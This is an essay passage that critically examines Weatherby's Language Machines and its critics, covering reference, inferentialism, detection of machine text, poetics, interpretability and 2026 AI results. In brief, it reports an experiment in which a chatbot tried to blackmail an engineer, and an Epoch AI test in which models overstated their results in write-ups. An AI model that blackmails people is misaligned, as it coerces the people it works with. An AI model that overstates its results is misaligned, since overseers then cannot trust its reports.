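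Weatherby's larger conclusion is that LLMs produce real language, even though they have no contact with the things they write about and don't mean to tell anybody anything. Because people can still read what LLMs write, use it and be hurt by it, he argues that language requires neither reference nor intent, and that both are uses people make of a system that already works. The literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, says this claim makes communicative intent "only a second order property" of sounds and symbols, and quotes Weatherby's statement that "Language is not thought or meaning as such" (p. 103). Weatherby likewise told Manley that the critics' phrase "synthetic text" makes no sense to him, because all text is artificial.

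If that is a claim about what a machine needs to write, LLMs are good evidence for it. They are weaker evidence about human language. Children learn many of their first words from people who point at things and try to tell them something, and an LLM's success doesn't show that children could do without this.

The book also reserves something for people. It distinguishes poetry, meaning language in new forms, from a poem, which someone arranges on purpose. In the passage Farrell quotes, a language model can write poetry but "only a person can write a poem". This sounds very much like an authenticity claim, and it relies on intention, as Bender's argument does. Weatherby can reply that he is only defining "poem" and that the distinction doesn't direct his research. But a critic who says that LLMs write sentences but do not make statements could give the same reply.

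### General poetics

Weatherby wants scholars to replace the dispute about the line with a "general poetics", which would study how people and machines produce meaning in words, numbers and images. As deontologistics describes it, this study would range from poetry to ideology. Poets look for unusual combinations of words. Ideology, in this sense, is language that takes the easiest path, such as the cluster that joins "vaxx" to "sheeple" and "masking". An LLM has learned these paths from enormous amounts of text, so scholars can use it to find them.

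In an example that Farrell quotes at length, Weatherby asked an LLM about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous work co-written by the philosopher Theodor Adorno, and got a relatively accurate answer. Then he asked about his colleague Matthew Handelman's much less famous book on Adorno's circle and mathematics. The output kept including the idea that mathematics is "socially constructed", which isn't Handelman's view. Weatherby guesses that the training data contained few texts on the topic, and that many of these came either from scholars who do hold that view or from far-right writers who accuse Adorno's group of relativism. On this account, the error reveals a "semantic package", a set of ideas that tend to appear together.

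This is a more interesting way to treat a mistake than counting it for or against the machine, but it is only a guess, as Weatherby acknowledges. Testing it would require searching the training texts, or training one model with the suspect material and another without it. Kirschenbaum points out another limitation, that the book seems to assume Indo-European languages whenever it discusses language as a whole and takes its examples only from English and German.

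### Whether a model's words refer

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen offered a different account in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), which REINCANTAMENTO raises as an objection to Weatherby. They argue that a model's words may refer to things because the model inherits those words from people who used them to refer. People rely on something similar. Most people who mention Saussure never met him and know little about him, but they still refer to him because they learned his name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

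Weatherby could reply that inherited reference plays no part in how the program works, because the program handles only text and would have learned the same things from the same text whether or not Saussure ever lived. But people would not have written the same text if Saussure had never lived. The patterns an LLM learns exist partly because generations of writers were trying to describe the world. LLMs show that a system can learn to write without any contact of its own with things, but they don't show that language could do without reference altogether.

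Mandelkern and Linzen's view also casts doubt on Weatherby's claim that *only* giving up the reference-first view of language will end remainder humanism. They keep reference central and argue that machines may be capable of it too. Someone who agreed with them could drop the line between human and machine without accepting any of Saussure's theory.

### Whether anyone can recognise machine text

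In support of his theory, Weatherby told Manley that teachers who believe they can recognise machine writing are "basically wrong", and that studies show neither people nor software can do it well. He took this as a sign that LLMs have captured language "along its most essential axis".

Five months earlier, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) had already given a more complicated picture. The study used 300 short English articles, half by journalists and half by LLMs. Four readers who did not use LLMs for writing judged the first 60. They identified about 57% of the machine articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for machine-written, which is close to guessing. They were still confident in their answers. Five readers who often used LLMs for writing judged all 300, and their majority vote was wrong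 only once.

So Weatherby may be right about many teachers, but he is wrong about practised readers. Even they did best as a group, and one of the five missed all 30 articles that the researchers had told a model to disguise. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds were similar to that of an early top scorer, so the result shows what experienced readers can do but not how common the skill is.

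Software is now very good at telling AI text from human text when nobody has altered it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Out of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram, but other studies report similar results. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on a sample of 200 human texts or on texts from recent models. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both tools very rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", though false alarms rose when "mixed" labels were counted too.

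Weatherby's doubts hold up better for mixed and disguised text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an LLM polish the abstracts of 642 published papers. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions of older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, although people had written all or most of the originals. The researchers then ran the LLM's versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and the two commercial detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. A university still can't rely on such a tool alone to tell whether a student did the work.

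These results remove one of Weatherby's reasons for thinking that LLMs produce real language, but they don't show that he is wrong. A person with a recognisable foreign accent is still speaking the language. LLM text can be recognisable in a similar way, since Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each company's models seem to write in their own dialect, so what they have learned is narrower than language in general.

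The clues that identified machine-written text even fit part of Weatherby's theory. The expert readers in Russell and colleagues' study most often mentioned vocabulary and sentence structure. They also noticed vaguely optimistic endings and quoted experts who all spoke the same way. One would expect roughly these traits from programs that follow the easiest paths through language.

Weatherby can accept that machine text is recognisable, because he never said that people and machines work alike, and his case against remainder humanism doesn't depend on their being alike. He told Manley that LLMs need massive amounts of data, while people seem to need little. He also said that LLMs have not captured intelligence, which he doubts is even a coherent idea.

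## How reviewers answered, and how the argument stands against newer models

Most reviewers of *Language Machines* agreed with Weatherby that the line between human and machine is a bad starting point. Several then reintroduced some version of that line, as Weatherby did in places.

### Agreement, and two meanings of the term

On his blog ayjay, the literary critic Alan Jacobs put Weatherby's definition next to a passage of his own from a year earlier, without comment. In the older passage, Jacobs recalls "the God of the gaps", a phrase he traces to the prison letters of the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer. Such a God has a place only where human knowledge fails, so he matters less with every discovery. Jacobs feared he was sliding into a "pedagogy of the gaps", setting only the assignments that chatbots happened to do badly. He decided to assume that chatbots would soon manage any assignment,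 and to work out what teaching should be after that.

Bonhoeffer still believed in God, but he wanted believers to look for God in what they know instead of in what they don't. A humanist can do something similar. Weatherby's argument also doesn't address the practical side of Jacobs's worry. A teacher who wants to find out whether a student can write needs to know what chatbots can do, whatever the teacher thinks makes people human.

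Farrell accepts much of the book but explains its key term differently, as "the claim that human authenticity is being eroded by inhuman systems". Weatherby defines a remainder humanist as someone who compares people with machines and claims whatever is left over as human, whereas Farrell's definition covers anyone who says that a system is damaging people. A factory worker who complains that the assembly line has made his job mindless fits only Farrell's definition, since he isn't claiming to do anything a machine can't. Weatherby makes similar complaints. He told Manley that LLMs are mainly tools in "the proletarianization of intellectual labor in capitalism", which would make him a remainder humanist by Farrell's definition.

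Kirschenbaum also reviewed the book favourably, but regrets that it ignores aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Weatherby missed an opportunity here, because some people with severe aphasia can still reason well, which suggests that language and thought are separable. Sean Barnes, a retired CIA officer, recommended the book to intelligence analysts in the March 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, and liked the idea of using a model's errors to map ideology. But he ends by warning that "fluency isn't intelligence" and "patterns aren't understanding", which are authenticity claims of the kind Weatherby wants people to give up. Barnes's better argument is that LLMs can't show how they reached a conclusion, which he also requires of human analysts.

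REINCANTAMENTO asks whether Weatherby's claim that LLMs mostly produce ready-made packages of ideas is "simply parroting under a more flattering description". It answers that the parrot theory is about repeated content, while Weatherby is describing repeated form, the ways in which people tend to put things. This is not quite fair to the parrot theory, since "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also describes stitching together "linguistic forms". The real difference is that Bender and her colleagues inferred from the repetition that nobody means anything by the text, while Weatherby infers that a good deal of human writing was already repetitive before machines learned from it.

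### Wolfendale's parrot

The philosopher Peter Wolfendale, who writes as deontologistics, says he waited ten years for someone to write this book, and he shares Weatherby's impatience with remainder humanism. But he doubts that anyone can study language for long while setting cognition aside, as Weatherby wants to do. He thinks the core of a sentence's meaning is its place in reasoning, that is, what follows from it and what would be a reason to believe it.

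This view is called inferentialism, and Wolfendale takes it from the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. If Los Angeles is west of New York, then anyone who knows what "west" and "east" mean can infer, without an extra premise, that New York is east of Los Angeles. Wolfendale calls this a material inference, and he holds that a word's meaning is what it contributes to such inferences.

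Brandom often uses the example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees something red. The bird may be as reliable as any person, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that a red thing isn't green, so Wolfendale denies that it understands the word, or even that it is asserting anything. He contrasts the parrot with a blind biologist, who can't identify a tiger by sight but must know that tigers are animals to be a biologist at all.

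An LLM trained only on text is much more like the biologist than the parrot. It has never seen red, but it can write that red things are coloured and answer questions that depend on this. The nickname "stochastic parrot" is therefore backwards by Wolfendale's test, since the parrot can see but can't reason.

Wolfendale still doesn't credit ordinary LLMs with full understanding. He distinguishes what a word implies from what it connotes. In most contexts "that's strange" and "that's queer", taken literally, support the same conclusions, but "queer" has other associations that can push a conversation in a different direction. LLMs learn both kinds of relation from the same text and don't separate them. He thinks this is why they have generally been better at keeping a style than at staying consistent.

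He suggests that "reasoning models" may be changing this. These LLMs write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Steps that merely sound right will tend to produce wrong answers, so the training should favour real implications over loose associations. Wolfendale calls this speculation. He agrees with Weatherby that LLMs first learn language as a system of signs, but he would call the result "pre or proto-cognitive", where Weatherby would call it non-cognitive.

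Inferentialism is also an alternative to the two options Weatherby gives his readers, Saussure and a theory in which words are basically labels. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, though a person can understand both phrases and still be surprised to learn this. Wolfendale says that Weatherby mistakenly treats Frege's term for reference as his account of meaning. A follower of Frege can explain what sentences mean by their role in reasoning, without putting reference first or treating language as a system of isolated signs.

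Weatherby could answer that language also contains inference. LLMs learned about east and west from text, so perhaps the study of signs can include inference. But some inferences are good and others are bad, and we can't tell which from a map of which words go together. The words in the cluster that joins "vaxx" to "sheeple" are strongly associated, but the cluster isn't a good argument for anything. Weatherby can describe it without talking about cognition, but to explain what is wrong with it, he also has to talk about reasons.

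He can more easily answer a reader who commented on Farrell's post. The reader, who had studied at Bologna, where the semiotician Umberto Eco worked, recalled that structuralism ran into trouble because understanding even simple sentences requires guessing what the speaker means. But people make the same guesses about LLM text, and often succeed even though there was no speaker. This supports Weatherby's view that a text can be readable without an author's intent, though it also suggests that readers still think about intent.

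A machine could pass Wolfendale's test for understanding, and he expects some machines to get closer to passing it, so his objection isn't a form of remainder humanism.

### Humanism without a remainder

A humanist can also accept everything Weatherby says about the remainder and reply that humanism never needed one. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who wrote *The AI Mirror*, defends humanism in Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026). She admits that humanists have often been "inappropriately exceptionalist", for example by imagining that other living things have no feelings, intelligence or moral standing. But she thinks this doesn't justify contempt for people, which she regards as a symptom of loneliness, overwork and failing institutions. People who give up a false belief about animals don't have to care less about each other. By the same reasoning, someone could accept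 that a machine had a mind and remain a humanist.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, from May 2026, comes from a much older tradition. *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley* (DiResta, Hale and Patja, 2026) says the encyclical treats AI as a moral fight over dignity and labour, among other things. Catholic teaching bases human dignity on the belief that God made people in his own image. *the anti-human*, an issue of the Christian humanist magazine Comment, also refers to "the irreducible dignity of persons made in the image of God", and objects to treating people's limits and dependence on others as defects. On this view, a newborn baby has full dignity although it can do almost nothing useful. No new program could reduce that dignity, because it never depended on comparing abilities.

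Such an argument will persuade only people who accept its religious premise. A secular humanist might say that people matter because they can suffer and care about their lives. This view doesn't rest on a remainder either, since it would still hold if machines could suffer. But it does mean that people will keep asking whether machines feel anything, for reasons unrelated to protecting human pride.

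Weatherby seems to hold some humanism of this kind. He complained to Manley that people preoccupied with superintelligence "devalue current human life", which assumes that human life has a value they overlook. He might still reject Vallor's or the Pope's account of that value, because structuralists have long doubted that a fixed human essence exists. But he would need a separate argument for this, because his case against the remainder applies only to people who define the human as whatever machines cannot do.

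### Weatherby's predictions and the results of 2026

In July 2025, Weatherby doubted that AI could produce serious mathematics or a great novel, and those doubts can now be compared with results. He told Write On! Radio that, beyond generic problems, AI might help people with their proofs but would not solve anything itself.

The prediction about mathematics has failed, because a model has now done far more than help a person with a proof. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every transformation of a certain broad kind, acting on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must carry some smaller space into itself, as a spinning globe's rotation carries its axis into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. *Has an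 artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras that month, explains that an internal Anthropic model found the argument. The company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

One wrong forecast doesn't make Weatherby a remainder humanist, because he never rested human worth on theorems. Hofstadter likewise didn't become one by changing his mind about chess. But Weatherby made the forecast while explaining that these systems imitate culture and that there is "a certain level" at which they can't operate. If his theory led him to expect that limit, the forecast's failure is some evidence against the theory, or at least against the way he was using it.

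Weatherby writes in his book that it should surprise everybody that machines could handle language "before logic, mathematical reasoning, or other features of cognition". This is partly right as history. Programs were proving theorems in symbolic logic in the 1950s, but machines did write fluent prose before they could do research-level mathematics. He didn't foresee how soon language models would go on to do that mathematics. Their progress fits Wolfendale's picture of a path from association to inference rather well. Weatherby could reply that mathematics is also written in signs, and that machines have just shown how much reasoning a system of signs can carry. That may be true, but he could then no longer use the machines' success with language to separate language from cognition so sharply.

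A proof checker can't settle whether a machine has written a great novel. Readers often take years to agree that a novel is great, and many would probably judge a book differently if they knew a machine had written it. Turing noticed that people are seldom impressed once they know the method is mechanical. Weatherby's prediction about novels could therefore be wrong and still go unrefuted for a long time.

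His remark to Manley in June 2025 that the emergence of superintelligence was "not occurring" is also harder to judge. One reason to expect superintelligence is that AI might take over the research that improves AI, but the 2026 evidence for that is less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

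So the models that can find important proofs were still weak at one kind of invention that superintelligence might require. This may be partly because a computer can check whether a proof is right, while judging whether a research idea is promising has to happen before anyone has a result. But the Epoch AI experiment only measures how far certain models had got by a certain date. Weatherby made the stronger claim that people were preparing for something that wasn't happening at all, and the mathematical results make this harder to believe than it was in 2025.

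Weatherby's theory of language doesn't settle whether AI systems could do harm by pursuing goals. Farrell, explaining Weatherby's position, writes that languages have biases but can't have goals, and that English will never decide to turn us into paperclips. That is true of English, but developers also train models to complete tasks and connect them to tools. A system that reliably works towards a result can do harm whether or not we call the result its goal.

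Weatherby told Write On! Radio about a student worried by an experiment in which a chatbot tried to blackmail an engineer. The student couldn't see where in the training data the idea had come from. Weatherby pointed out that a computer turning on people is the most common science-fiction plot about AI. He is probably right about the source, but a program that learned blackmail from stories could still blackmail somebody.

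### Who can write a poem

The book takes its distinction between poetry and a poem from the poet and programmer Allison Parrish. Under this distinction, only a person can write a poem. In the passage Farrell quotes, a poem "unites poetry with an intention".

The definition requires an intention but doesn't specify who can have one, so by itself it doesn't draw a line between humans and machines. The conclusion that "only a person can write a poem" needs the further premise that only people have intentions, which does draw that line. If the premise is only about today's programs, a later program might refute it. If it covers any machine, whatever it does, Weatherby needs to give readers the same explanation he demands from Bender.

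Parrish's definition can also be read more generously. Suppose someone finds four good lines in a chatbot's output and publishes only those, under a title. By the definition, the result is a poem, and the person made it by choosing and arranging the words, as poets already do with lines from newspapers. On this reading, "poem" would name something people do with language, and the definition wouldn't rank anybody's abilities.

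The Jester's *the third Yes*, a review by Daniel Bashir, draws on Derrida to develop a similar thought. Bashir distinguishes processing a text from countersigning it, which means putting your name to the words and letting them bind you. An LLM can write "yes" or "I promise", but nobody is bound until a person sends or publishes the message. He argues that more training will not close this gap. This is mostly a point about responsibility, though it sounds like a claim about a human remainder. A ten-year-old who could draft a flawless mortgage contract would still not be able to sign it. Courts could also one day hold machines to their promises without making people any less human.

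Matter of Things' *AIs Need Time To Work* accuses Bashir of trying to recover ground for structuralism, which other theories replaced because it couldn't account for time, responsibility and use. The charge is harsh on Bashir, who calls the return to Saussure "not a final resting place", but it applies better to Weatherby. He told Manley that an LLM gives us a slice through a recent state of written language, because it doesn't learn while people talk to it. He thinks this matches Saussure's view that past usage survives as a kind of sediment in the present system. We may be able to learn what "I promise" means from that sediment, but not whether anyone has kept the promise.

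### Reading minds in the numbers

Weatherby's most recent contribution, *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026), extends his argument to the inside of AI models. It criticises interpretability, the research that tries to work out what happens there and why. *Magnifica Humanitas* had called for more of this research, and at its launch Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that researchers had found internal states in models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

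Weatherby and colleagues think claims like this repeat an old mistake, reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. Their main example is the history of IQ. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists such as Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. They used factor analysis to reduce the many scores to a single number, which they took to measure a real thing, intelligence. But Weatherby and colleagues, following the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, point out that the method will produce a number from almost anything, even data about oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers. They add that AI researchers don't agree about what internal representations are or how to find them.

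This is a good warning about names. If researchers find a pattern of activity when a model writes about danger, calling it "fear" adds something the measurement didn't show. Olah's word "functionally" allows for this, and he said in the same speech that he didn't know what the findings meant.

The comparison with IQ is less fair to the better experiments, because researchers can change the patterns inside a model. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a pattern in Claude that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in conversations about other subjects. Nobody could do this with a principal component calculated from data on oak trees and cat whiskers. The experiment shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, but changing the model's output won't show whether a pattern that works like fear involves any feeling.

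*Reify This* makes a better argument than the attempts to separate humans from machines that Weatherby attacks elsewhere, because it doesn't contrast fake machine minds with real human ones. It is just as critical of what psychologists have done to people. Weatherby's earlier doubt about whether intelligence is a coherent idea also applied to people.

It also creates a difficulty for his own book. His "poetic heat map" treats a model's numbers as an instance of Jakobson's poetic function, which is an abstraction too. If Olah needs more evidence to compare a pattern of numbers to fear, Weatherby also needs more to call one poetic. He could look for it in the same way, by changing those numbers and checking whether the model's handling of form gets worse before its factual accuracy does.
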